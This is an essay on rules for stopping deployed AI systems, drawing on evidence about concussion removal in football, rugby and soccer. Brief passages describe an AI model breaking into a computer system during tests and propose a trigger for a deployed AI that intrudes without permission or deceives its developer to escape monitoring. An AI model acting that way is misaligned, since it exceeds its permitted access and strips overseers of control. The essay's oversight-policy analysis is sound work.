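The framework puts an outsider in charge and fixes the grounds in advance, but it does not provide for removal on suspicion. Three of the violations concern a missing or poor assessment. The last requires somebody to have assessed the model and found the danger, which is like diagnosing the concussion in football. If a running model did something alarming that nobody could yet explain, the developer would have up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and such an incident is not a listed violation.

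The federal order came two days after Amodei's essay. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a law that lays down a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. The company said this order did not meet that standard. The government had not explained its security concern in its letter, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

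Anthropic had its own sales to protect, but critics outside the company also objected to the procedure. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that favours AI safety measures, called the federal approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He did not object to recalling dangerous products, provided that the government did it openly and fairly.

If the list of signs were fixed, a developer could not explain away a listed sign, and an official could not invent one to punish a company that had fallen out of favour.

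Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability. She doubts that release is the right time for a check, because companies eager to launch will press for any test before it to finish quickly. She would have assessors examine each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. These examinations would catch slow changes, and a removal rule would cover what happens between them.

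A concussion-style rule for AI might read as follows. The draft is an illustration, and its time limits are placeholders.

1. Sign: the rule applies when a deployed AI system enters a computer system without permission, or deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test that tries to provoke this.
2. Observer: staff, customers and outside evaluators may report the sign, and the developer must report it within an hour of learning of it.
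3. Decision-maker: a duty officer at a public agency, whose pay and prospects do not depend on the developer's sales, orders the suspension and chooses its unit: one session, one customer, one capability or the whole model.
4. Default: the suspension starts before the examination, and the system stays off while doubt remains.
5. Return: the system comes back when an independent evaluator confirms that there was no danger or that the developer has removed it. The order lapses after seven days unless a court extends it.
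6. Penalty: a developer that hides a sign or ignores an order pays a fine that rises with its worldwide revenue.

Most of this has a precedent. The deception sign comes from California's SB 53, and the court's role and the scale of the fine come from Anthropic's options. The default comes from football and is stricter than OpenAI's 30-minute rule. As in Ontario, the person who orders the removal does not have to diagnose the problem, but a mistake by this officer could have far more serious consequences than a mistake by a coach.

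### The developer should decide

OpenAI comes closest to this position, though it has not claimed that outsiders should never have the power. Shortly before Anthropic's framework appeared, OpenAI published its own plan for governing advanced AI. The plan's evaluator cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out. Later that month, federal officials insisted on approving the customers for a new OpenAI model one by one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company had informed the government this was "not our preferred long-term model".

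Yet OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. Together, these statements leave the power to stop a deployed system with the developer and give outsiders some input.

One reason to leave the decision to stop a system with its developer is that the developer usually sees the evidence first. It trains the model, tests it before anyone else, and keeps the records of how people use it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model was still unreleased, and the company settled on that classification weeks later. An official would have learned of such evidence only if the company or an evaluator with similar access had shared it.

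The break-in at Hugging Face in July is an awkward case for this argument because the victim saw the sign first. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Once OpenAI knew, it deactivated the unreleased research model involved, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access, which no outsider could have done directly. Nolan mentions no similar step for the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released.

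The developer may also understand the evidence best. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company cannot predict every problem from theory and has to learn from "iterative deployment", releasing systems in stages and studying what happens in real use. If that is right, engineers will keep finding faults that nobody had listed. A rule based on a fixed list of signs would miss those faults and might stop a harmless system that matched the list. A suspension would also interrupt the use that engineers learn from. This argument is stronger for unfamiliar failures than for break-ins, which anyone could have listed years ago.

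A developer can also act faster than an official. With Control Room, OpenAI can halt a research job in seconds, while an official would first have to hear of the problem, understand it and send an order. The developer's intervention can be narrower, too. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and relies on monitoring to find successful attacks and shut them down one at a time. The federal order in June covered only foreign nationals, but to comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everybody.

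The last argument is against making promises that may become outdated. Anthropic once pledged to stop training a model that crossed a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and has since replaced the pledge with more flexible responses. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred the new policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". At its strongest, the objection is that a fixed trigger commits a company to what it believed when it set the trigger. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the old test may measure the wrong thing, or a different precaution may do more good than a halt. In *Our principles*, OpenAI makes a similar case for adaptability and promises to be open about when and why its principles change.

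In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. The NFL takes a player's helmet for much the same reason. The story therefore supports constraining a company in advance. Anyone who objects to that constraint has to believe that the company's judgement will stay sound when stopping its system becomes expensive.

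The developer's role gets some support from Irving (2026), who wants companies to stop more often. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* argues that a company can define a pause in terms of its own projects and teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Irving is writing about training, but the point applies at least as well to suspending a deployed system, because the developer knows which customers and services depend on the model.

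Developers sometimes hold back without an order. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay. This was real restraint, but withdrawing a popular product would be a harder test because it would take something away from paying customers.

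### A stop makes sense only if rivals are bound too

A company that stops alone may lose its customers, and perhaps its lead, to a less careful competitor. Staff and executives at the leading developers made this argument in three statements in 2026, all mainly about development.

The first view is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on 4 June. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Favaro and Clark think slowing down to prepare for this would probably be good, if it were possible. One company could pause immediately, but they think this would do little except change who was in front. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

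Such an agreement would be hard to reach because several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, each with proof that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that continued in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A concussion rule specifies all three by naming the sign that removes a player, the test for returning, and the person who decides.

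The second statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was not a revolt against management.

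In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all the leading developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for an international effort. In their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they also urged the developers to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability.

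Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the third statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They want the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

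Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a duty to prove safeguards before each step would be a limit if somebody enforced it.

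Even people who fear the AI race disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the view that such a company must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival allows. A two-month lead would give them two months to study safety on the most advanced models in existence. A company that had already dropped out could not do this, because it would no longer have a lead.

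Irving replied that this describes the weakest kind of unilateral pause. A company could stop training, invite the others to follow, and start again if they did not. Its researchers would work on alignment and products during the pause, which would limit its potential losses. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour.

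Part of this reasoning applies to deployed systems. If one company withdraws a model because attackers can misuse it, and a competitor sells an equally capable one, the attackers can switch. Anthropic made this point in June, when it said that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If many models share a dangerous ability, a stop aimed at that ability therefore has to apply to all of them.

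The three statements call for collective action because the danger they describe comes from the whole industry's progress. When the fault is in a single model, such as one that has learned to break out of its restrictions, withdrawing that model removes that danger even if every competitor carries on. Competitors need to be under the same rule, but they do not need to stop at the same time. Similarly, football's concussion protocol binds both clubs, but only the player with the suspected injury leaves the field.

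Cheating would also be easier to spot, because anyone with an account can check whether a public model still answers, whereas a training run can continue in private. Use by a company's own staff would remain hard to see from outside. The measure would also have to change, because perplexity measures a model's capability and would not reveal that a model already in use had begun to misbehave. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, offers something more useful for this purpose by calling for common incident-reporting protocols, through which one company could alert the others to a warning sign.

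Anthropic has adopted a restriction that falls between a pause in training and a suspension. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to improve future ones, though it may use it for other things. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

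Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost too small to discuss. He compared the company to a driver who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Still, Anthropic adopted the rule without waiting for its competitors. Developers can evidently accept a light restriction alone, and the argument about rivals matters more as the restriction becomes more burdensome.

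### Stop rules will fail or do more harm than good

The Internet Governance Project, a group that researches internet policy, has argued for years that a global pause in AI development cannot work because every government and every computer firm would have to comply, and some do not want to. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough to stop or to let foreign inspectors examine their most advanced software and hardware. Each would have a reason to cheat, since the leader in AI expects military and commercial advantages. Even if inspectors caught every violation, no one could force a major power to comply.

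The group is unimpressed by Anthropic's promise to research verification methods. The group once tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that working out what to build was relatively easy, but rival states would not commit to an institution that required them to share data and perhaps give up an advantage.

The group also objects that a working pause would be worse than a failed one, because it would require surveillance and control of computing throughout the world. It fears, too, that talk of catastrophe encourages governments to treat AI as a weapon. It cites the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon. Officials then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians to preserve their own ability to spy. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers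 can give federal agencies confidential access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before wider release. The group accepts that such models pose real cybersecurity risks but is wary of any review of communication technology by security agencies.

Others doubt that the companies mean what they say. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that Amodei wants to keep going at full speed and that a slowdown is "literally impossible", if only because Elon Musk would never agree to one. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's next appeal to slow down three months later, while the White House resisted it. Giansiracusa may still be right, because it is easy to endorse a slowdown without acting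 on it.

*Scientific American* also noted that Anthropic had issued its June warning days after filing confidentially to go public. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to bring fresh accusations that the company favours strict rules because they would lock in its dominance. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but these concerns are a reason not to let the largest developers write the list of warning signs.

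A pause might also be hard to reverse. In the pseudonymous forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now advances quickly because investment keeps growing, and that investors are easily scared off. A pause meant to last months could therefore end the boom, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. wolajacy also thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, a judgement many readers will reject even if they accept the economic argument.

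These objections apply to some deployed systems more than others. A worldwide moratorium needs every government to take part, but a single government can suspend a model that runs on a company's own servers if it has authority over that company. It could not suspend downloaded weights or services based abroad, and some users would switch to those. Briefly suspending one model is also unlikely to end an investment boom, unless investors come to expect that any product could be withdrawn without warning.

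The worry about state power applies almost unchanged to AI systems. An official who can switch off a model on security grounds controls a tool that many people use to write, study and work. The encryption precedent suggests that a government may keep such a power long after the original reason for it has weakened.

Someone can reject a pause in training and still favour suspensions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to forgo, and that companies can build it safely. Yet he comes close to the reasoning behind the concussion rule when he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when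 something looks wrong".

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Do people obey a mandatory removal rule, and does it reduce harm? The case for copying the sports rule assumes that it works in sport.
2. Can anyone define a warning sign well enough to act on it before knowing the cause? Anthropic wants fixed grounds, while OpenAI expects failures that nobody foresaw.
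3. Can the decision-maker be independent of the developer's sales without becoming a tool of the government?
4. What does a stop cost, and who pays if there was no danger? Anthropic and its critics have both pointed to harm from a badly founded order.
5. Can a stop rule survive competition, or will customers and attackers simply move to a model that is still running?

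## Whether mandatory removal is obeyed and reduces harm in sport

The case for copying the sports rule assumes that players with suspected concussions leave the field and that leaving helps them. To test the first assumption, researchers have mostly watched recordings of matches, counted blows to the head, and noted who examined the player and whether he kept playing. In these studies, compliance is poor in soccer and much better in rugby, though rugby still misses some concussions.

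### In soccer, most players carried on

An international panel, the Concussion in Sport Group, recommends that a physician or another licensed clinician evaluate any athlete who shows a sign of concussion. FIFA, which governs world soccer, endorsed this advice. Michael Cusimano, a neurosurgeon, led a study of whether teams at the 2014 men's World Cup followed it.

His observers looked for six visible signs, including disorientation, loss of balance and clutching the head. Shepherd said in the hospital's account of the study that 22 players showed three or more signs, and that 19 of them returned during the same game after assessments averaging 84 seconds. In 27 cases, only another player or the referee looked at the player before he went straight back.

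The team repeated the exercise for the 2016 European Championship and found 69 possible concussions in 51 games (Oliveira, 2019, *Potential concussions in elite soccer are not assessed according to international expert*). Sideline medical staff assessed 19 of the players, all of whom played on. The 2018 World Cup was little better, where medical staff assessed 31 of 87 players and took three out of the match. When they stopped play for an assessment, the assessment took about a minute, while the standard sideline test takes at least ten.

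These figures don't show how many concussions the doctors missed. Cusimano's team counted any blow to the head after which a player could not immediately resume play, and it treated staying down for five seconds as a sign of concussion. Nearly every event therefore included at least one sign, although some players stay down to win a free kick. A player who held a bleeding nose would probably have shown two signs.

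Other researchers, using different lists of signs, found far fewer worrying cases. *Video review of the frequency and assessment of head impacts*, a study of FIFA's 2021 Arab Cup, counted 88 impacts, only seven of which produced a video sign of possible concussion. In *Potential head injuries in professional women's football* (2026), which covers four international tournaments from 2021 to 2024, medical staff assessed 36 percent of the 362 players with a possible head injury, and 73 percent of the 84 who showed visible signs. The staff were evidently picking out the more serious cases, but they did not assess 23 players with visible signs.

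Assessment rates show no clear trend over time. rdnewsnow's *Female soccer players more likely to have medical assessments after head trauma* (2020) reports that half the women with head collisions at the 2019 World Cup were assessed, compared with a third of the men at earlier tournaments. *Characteristics of potential head injury situations at the FIFA World Cup Qatar* (Peek, Aiello and colleagues, 2024) reports 149 possible head injuries at the 2022 men's World Cup. Play stopped for an assessment on the pitch in 23 percent of them, and four players left as concussion substitutes.

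*Soccer (football) and brain health*, a review of the medical evidence, suggests that teams disregard the medical advice partly because the recommended test takes a player out of the match for 10 to 15 minutes. Although FIFA had endorsed the advice, in 2018 a team still had to play a man short for that time or use up a substitution.

### Rugby made removal part of the laws of the game

Research from 2008 found that 58 percent of rugby union players diagnosed with a concussion after a match had stayed on the field after the injury, according to BMJ's *Why reinforcing good practice around head #BUMPs and re-thinking what makes us* (2021). More recent research puts the share of concussed players who stay on below 10 percent.

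World Rugby, the sport's governing body, introduced a pitch-side test for elite matches in 2012 and wrote the full Head Injury Assessment process into the laws in August 2015. A player with a clear sign of concussion, such as a convulsion or loss of balance, must leave the match and cannot return. If the diagnosis is unclear, the team's doctor, the match-day doctor or the referee must send him for an examination of up to ten minutes, while a temporary replacement plays. Doctors examine him again within three hours, and once more after two nights' rest, even if he passed the first check.

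At the 2015 World Cup, World Rugby could treat a breach of the process as misconduct. World Rugby noted after the tournament that the match-day doctor, who was independent of the teams, could also remove an injured player without anyone's agreement. An NFL consultant has no such general power over a player's return.

Fuller, Fuller and Kemp (2017), in *Evaluation of World Rugby's concussion management process*, followed all 639 players through that tournament. Doctors diagnosed 24 concussions, which came to light in four ways:

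- 14 players showed clear signs and left at once
- 4 failed the ten-minute check and stayed off
- 1 passed the check, returned to the match, and received a diagnosis after the last examination
- 5 had no check during the match and received a diagnosis afterwards

The process therefore removed 18 of the 24, or three in four. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the rules automatically counted anyone with a clear sign as concussed, so none of those 14 removals could be a false alarm. World Rugby, which paid for the study, announced that no concussed player had returned to play after a check, but the paper records one who did.

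Gardner, Kohler and colleagues (2018) reached a similar figure by a different method in *The Use of Sideline Video Review to Facilitate Management Decisions*. They examined 83 matches played by Australia's five professional teams. Doctors had noticed 47 significant head impacts during play. Two of the researchers, who did not know what the doctors had decided, then rewatched every match and found 23 more. Doctors eventually diagnosed 34 concussions among the players. In 26 of these cases the player had been permanently removed during the match, in three the player had returned after passing the check, and in five nobody had noticed the impact.

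In both studies, most of the concussed players who stayed on had never been checked. The main problem was that nobody noticed the injury in time, rather than that players defied an order to leave or doctors examined them and made a mistake. Similarly, in later English data, about 20 percent of concussions in the elite men's game came to light only after the match, with no check during it, according to BMJ. In more than half of these cases, the medical staff had missed a visible sign or not acted on it.

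The size of rugby's improvement is uncertain. World Rugby says the share of players cleared to play on who turned out to be concussed fell from 53 percent in 2011 to 12 percent in 2014. For the same measure, Irish Rugby's *Enhancements Made To Pitchside Head Injury Assessment Process* gives 56 percent before the 2012 trial and 13 percent after it began. The 58 percent figure is a share of concussed players, so it is not quite comparable. Players and doctors also received more education about concussion over the same years, so some of the change would probably have happened without the rule.

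When doctors take more players off for examination, they find mild concussions that they would once have missed, and those players are already off the field. The percentage removed then rises even if doctors overlook as many injured players as before. But the fall in the percentage left on the field, from more than half to around a tenth, is probably too large to be explained by this alone.

Below the professional level, players also seem more likely to be removed when a trained person is present. In *Association of Sex With Adolescent Soccer Concussion Incidence and Characteristics*, 82 percent of 1,507 young players with a recorded concussion left the game or practice that day. The odds of removal were about three times as high when an athletic trainer took part in the first evaluation. These figures leave out unrecorded concussions, so the true rate of removal is probably lower.

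### Players who came off recovered sooner

The best-known evidence that removal helps comes from R.J. Elbin, a concussion researcher at the University of Arkansas. He and his colleagues compared 35 athletes who came off immediately after a concussion with 34 who played on (Healio, 2016). The athletes' average age was about 15 and a half.

The athletes who came off took 22 days to recover on average, and those who played on took 44. The second group also had worse symptoms and lower scores on tests of memory and thinking, in the first week and over the rest of the month. Their odds of needing at least three weeks to recover were almost nine times as high. Recovery times varied a lot within both groups, so some athletes who played on recovered sooner than some who left immediately.

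The researchers compared athletes who had been removed from play with athletes who had kept playing, because it would have been unethical to assign concussed teenagers to play on. The athletes all came from one specialist clinic, which saw 95 patients with sports concussions between September and December 2014, according to The Hospitalist. This could exaggerate the benefit of removal. A teenager who played on and felt fine two days later would have had little reason to visit a specialist, so the clinic may have seen mainly those who fared badly after playing on. The study could also understate the benefit if the removed athletes had worse injuries to begin with, since coaches are quickest to remove a player who is visibly dazed.

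The study also can't show why the second group recovered more slowly. They may have taken further blows, exercise may have aggravated the injury, or they may have started resting and seen a doctor later than the first group. The cause makes little difference to a coach, since removal addresses all three.

The same gap did not appear in a small comparison from rugby's 2015 World Cup. The 14 players who left at once with clear signs were out for 7.9 days on average. The four whose concussions doctors confirmed only at the last examination, three of whom had finished their matches, were out for 8.8. With only four players in the second group, the small difference could easily be chance, and everyone had to follow the same graduated programme before returning, which would have evened out the times. The doubling of recovery time in teenagers at a specialist clinic also may not carry over to professionals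 under close medical care.

Immediate removal probably shortens recovery. The difference in Elbin's study is large and fits what doctors understand about a brain that is still healing. However, the doubling of recovery time among athletes who kept playing is a rough estimate from 69 people.

### Why a good rule can raise the count

After a league or legislature introduces a removal rule, the number of recorded concussions is a poor guide to whether concussions have fallen, because it also depends on how many are noticed.

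Suppose a league has 100 concussions a season and its doctors find 50. A new rule then prevents ten concussions a season, and doctors now find 80 percent of the remaining 90. The official count goes up from 50 to 72, although fewer players have been hurt.

The NFL's figures show how hard it is to separate a change in injuries from a change in detection. The Boston Globe reported that the league recorded 243 concussions in 2016 and 281 in 2017. The increase may be partly chance. Front Office Sports' *Following Protocol* reported that diagnosed concussions rose 18 percent in the 2022 regular season from the year before. Robb Rehberg, who coordinates the league's game-day medical operations, thought they rose because doctors and spotters were getting better at identifying them.

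The NFL official may well be right, since the league had widened its no-go list that October and spotters stopped play at nearly twice the previous season's rate. But an official would naturally prefer this explanation to the alternative, that the game had become more dangerous, and the totals are consistent with both.

Fuller and colleagues point out that recorded concussions in elite rugby rose over about ten years from roughly 4 to 13 per 1,000 hours of play, while the overall injury rate stayed the same. If players had been hitting each other much harder, broken bones and torn ligaments should have become more common too. Better detection is therefore the more likely cause of most of the rise.

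If a stop rule for AI systems required developers to report warning signs, reported incidents would probably jump in the first year. Opponents could cite the jump as evidence that the rule had failed.

### American state laws and repeat concussions

In 2009 Washington became the first US state to pass a youth concussion law, named after an injured player, Zackery Lystedt. It required teams to remove athletes with a suspected head injury, to keep them out until a trained health professional approved their return, and to educate coaches, parents and athletes. By 2014 every state and the District of Columbia had a similar law, though details varied.

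In *New and Recurrent Concussions in High-School Athletes*, Yang, Comstock and colleagues (2017) looked for an effect of the laws in athletic trainers' injury reports from a national sample of high schools. The reports covered nine sports from 2005 to 2016 and included 8,043 concussions, about 11 percent of them in athletes who had already had one. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a law with the trend after it.

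Repeat concussions are a better measure of a removal rule than new ones, because the rule works by keeping a concussed athlete from taking a second blow before he recovers. Both new and repeat concussions were rising before the laws and kept rising immediately afterwards. Jingzhen Yang, who led the study, told Healio (2017) that concussions increase at first because more people learn to recognise the signs. About 2.6 years after the laws took effect, the rate of repeat concussions began to fall. Science News' *Laws to protect athletes’ brains do reduce concussions* puts the drop at roughly 10 percent.

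A delay of more than two years is plausible for laws that rely on coaches and parents changing their habits, but it also leaves time for other causes to affect the result. The measure is also imprecise, since a "repeat" concussion could come long after the first, when the athlete had fully recovered and a removal rule would have made no difference.

Data from a longer period have made the result less certain. Arakkal, Barón and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of traumatic brain injury state laws among high school athletes*, used the same reporting system with two more school years and 16,670 concussions. They measured time from the month each state passed its law, because publicity was greatest then, and estimated from the data when the trend changed. After the laws passed, the trend in new concussions turned down by about 1.1 percent a month, which was statistically significant.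 The figure for repeat concussions was 0.6 percent, with a margin of error that included no change.

If removal caused the decline, repeat concussions should have fallen faster than new ones. The study doesn't establish whether they did. Its separate estimates suggest that repeat concussions fell more slowly, but its direct comparison found that they fell faster by 0.15 percent a month, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New concussions may have declined because of safer play or less contact in practice, or because athletes became less willing to report symptoms. Arakkal and colleagues also compared states that specified which health professionals could clear an athlete with states that did not. Repeat concussions seemed to fall faster in states that specified this, as expected if a proper return test matters, but that difference could also be due to chance.

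Neither study had a good comparison group. More than half the states passed their laws in 2011, when concussion was in the news nationwide, and soon every state had one. Both studies also drew on schools with certified athletic trainers, where compliance is probably better than average. Some single-state studies found that recorded concussions doubled after the law, while others found no significant change.

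### What is known about Rowan's Law

CTV's *Ontario sees nearly 10 per cent drop in sports-related traumatic brain injuries* (September 2025) reported that these injuries fell by nine percent between 2018 and 2019, around the time the province introduced Rowan's Law. But the researchers cautioned that they had not designed their study to test the law.

Mandatory removal probably did not cause the fall, since sport organisations' duty to remove athletes began only in 2022. School boards updated their rules in 2020, but they had followed an older concussion policy since 2015, according to the Government of Ontario. Publicity about Rowan Stringer's death and the new act could have made people more careful earlier, but that would be an effect of awareness, not of mandatory removal.

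The study also counted injuries that led to hospital care, but this number can change for many reasons. *The Potential of Telemedicine to Improve Pediatric Concussion Care* cites a 4.4-fold increase over earlier years in Ontario's emergency department figures for young people, and nobody takes this as evidence that sport became four times as dangerous. A removal law should, if anything, send more athletes to a doctor, because they need medical clearance to return. Fewer hospital visits could mean that fewer athletes were injured, that more families went to their own physician, or that coaches were not sending athletes for care.

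The province has been slow to collect better data. The Government of Ontario's *Minister's Year Five Progress Report on Rowan's Law (Concussion Safety), 2018* said the province had carried out 18 of the 21 recommendations from the law's advisory committee. The three unfinished ones all concerned collecting and analysing data, including a yearly public count of concussions. Two years later, the government's *Minister's Year Seven Progress Report on Rowan's Law (Concussion Safety), 2018* credited the law with reducing the pressure to play after a head injury and transforming the culture of sport.

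Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many Ontario clubs and schools follow the province's removal rule. The clubs' own removal records would be a start. A club that recorded no removals in five seasons of ice hockey, for instance, would warrant an inspection. Anyone who writes a stop rule for AI could avoid this problem by starting to collect data before the rule takes effect, so that there is a baseline to compare with.

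### Players who keep quiet

All these rules are harder to apply when a player feels dizzy and tells no one. Researchers have estimated that 50 to 70 percent of concussions go unreported or undetected, according to Healio. Some athletes don't realise they have a concussion, while others suspect it and keep playing because "they don't want to let their teammates down", as Elbin told the Associated Press in *Playing with sports concussion doubles recovery time* (2016).

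We don't know whether the laws changed this, because there are no good figures on concealment from before and after them. Elbin's study suggests the problem may have persisted. His patients came to the clinic in autumn 2014, when every state had passed a concussion law, and about half of those he compared had kept playing after their injury. Patients at a specialist clinic don't represent all athletes, so the study provides little evidence of how common this was.

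A strict rule might even encourage players to hide symptoms, since they know that any mention of a headache will take them out of the game. Teaching them the risks of playing with a concussion encourages them to report it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much a player has to lose by sitting out, which is more for a professional with a contract to earn than for a twelve-year-old.

The NFL has responded by relying less on the player and more on spotters and video, but these can't detect a headache, so a player with no outward signs can still finish the game. A developer that would lose sales by reporting a warning sign has a similar reason to keep quiet, and an outside observer would need access to the system's records to notice the omission.

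### The brain decades later

The studies of compliance followed players for a match or a few days, and Elbin followed his patients until they recovered. None of these studies measured brain health in later life, which worries many players and their families most. Three concussion specialists describe the science of long-term effects from repeated brain trauma as "still in its infancy" (O'Halloran, Kontos and Collins, 2022, in *Concussion and Sport*).

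*Evaluating R2Play, A Novel Multidomain Return-to-Play Assessment Tool for Concussion* cites evidence that athletes have a significantly higher risk of injury for a year after they return to play, which may mean that some go back before their brains have fully recovered. Ontario and every US state have rules on medical clearance, but doctors have no single objective test of recovery to base clearance on.

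To find out whether removal protects the brain over a lifetime, researchers would have to follow players for decades and know which concussions each had played through. They would also have to separate the effect of playing on after those concussions from the effect of thousands of smaller blows that no removal rule prevents. The NFL adopted its broad same-day ban in December 2009, so most players who have spent their whole careers under it are still under 40. Autopsy evidence on chronic traumatic encephalopathy is many years away for most of them.

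## Whether a warning sign can be defined well enough to act on

A removal rule works only if somebody recognises the sign in time. Sports leagues have trained people to watch for visible signs and given doctors a standard test, and rugby has more recently put sensors in players' mouthguards. All of these methods produce errors, and researchers have counted many of them.

### What an observer can see

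Few visible signs are both common and reliable. *Spontaneous Headshake after a Kinematic Event (SHAAKE)* cites a study of six signs in National Rugby League players. The most sensitive sign, a blank look, appeared in only 54 percent of concussions. The most specific, a stiffening of the body called tonic posturing, was absent in 99 percent of players without a concussion.

These two signs justify different responses. Tonic posturing is so rarely a false alarm that a league can remove a player for the rest of the day because of it. A blank look is a good reason to examine a player, but a league that relied on it alone would miss nearly half of its concussions.

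The quality of the NFL's spotters is hard to judge. The league's 2017 figures do not separate their alerts from those of trainers, doctors and officials. The share of players diagnosed after doctors had cleared them was 6 in 488, and it was similar in other recent years, according to the NFL Physicians Society. That share leaves out any hit that everyone overlooked.

The league also reviewed three possible breaches of the protocol that year, a small number compared with the 633 evaluations, and fined one club for failing to examine a player. These reviews check whether staff followed the protocol, but staff can follow every step and still send a concussed player back into the game.

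### Rugby's ten-minute check

Rugby has better figures, because doctors examine every player again after the match, including those who passed the first check. *The performance of the World Rugby Head Injury Assessment Screening Tool* (Fuller, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used these later examinations to assess the doctors' first decisions in elite matches from September 2015 to June 2018. Medical staff noticed 1,739 significant head impacts in those matches. In 499, the player showed a clear sign and left the match for good. The rest were uncertain, and the researchers knew the final diagnosis in 1,118 of these.

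Doctors eventually diagnosed 448 concussions in this uncertain group. After the first check, they had kept 343 of these players off and sent the other 105 back on. They had also kept off 90 of the 670 players who turned out not to have a concussion, so their decisions to keep a player off were right 79 percent of the time.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if doctors had applied the test's cut-offs mechanically. One cut-off would have removed any player who did worse than his own preseason result on any part of the test, and the other used a standard pass mark for everyone.

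| How the decision is made | Concussed players removed | Other players removed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 77% | 13% |
| Strict comparison with the player's own baseline | 90% | 66% |
| Strict standard pass marks | 80% | 31% |

The strict baseline rule would have removed two thirds of the players who had no concussion. Many players do slightly worse in the middle of a match for ordinary reasons. Among players who had a baseline and whom doctors sent back to play, 61 percent did worse than their baseline on at least one part of the assessment. The most common was a heel-to-toe walk, which they typically completed two or three seconds more slowly.

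Fuller and colleagues conclude that doctors should keep using their judgement, but their overall measure of accuracy does not account for the fact that a missed concussion may be much worse than an unnecessary removal. Compared with the doctors, the strict baseline rule would have removed about six more healthy players for each extra concussion it caught. A league that cared enough about missed concussions might accept those extra removals.

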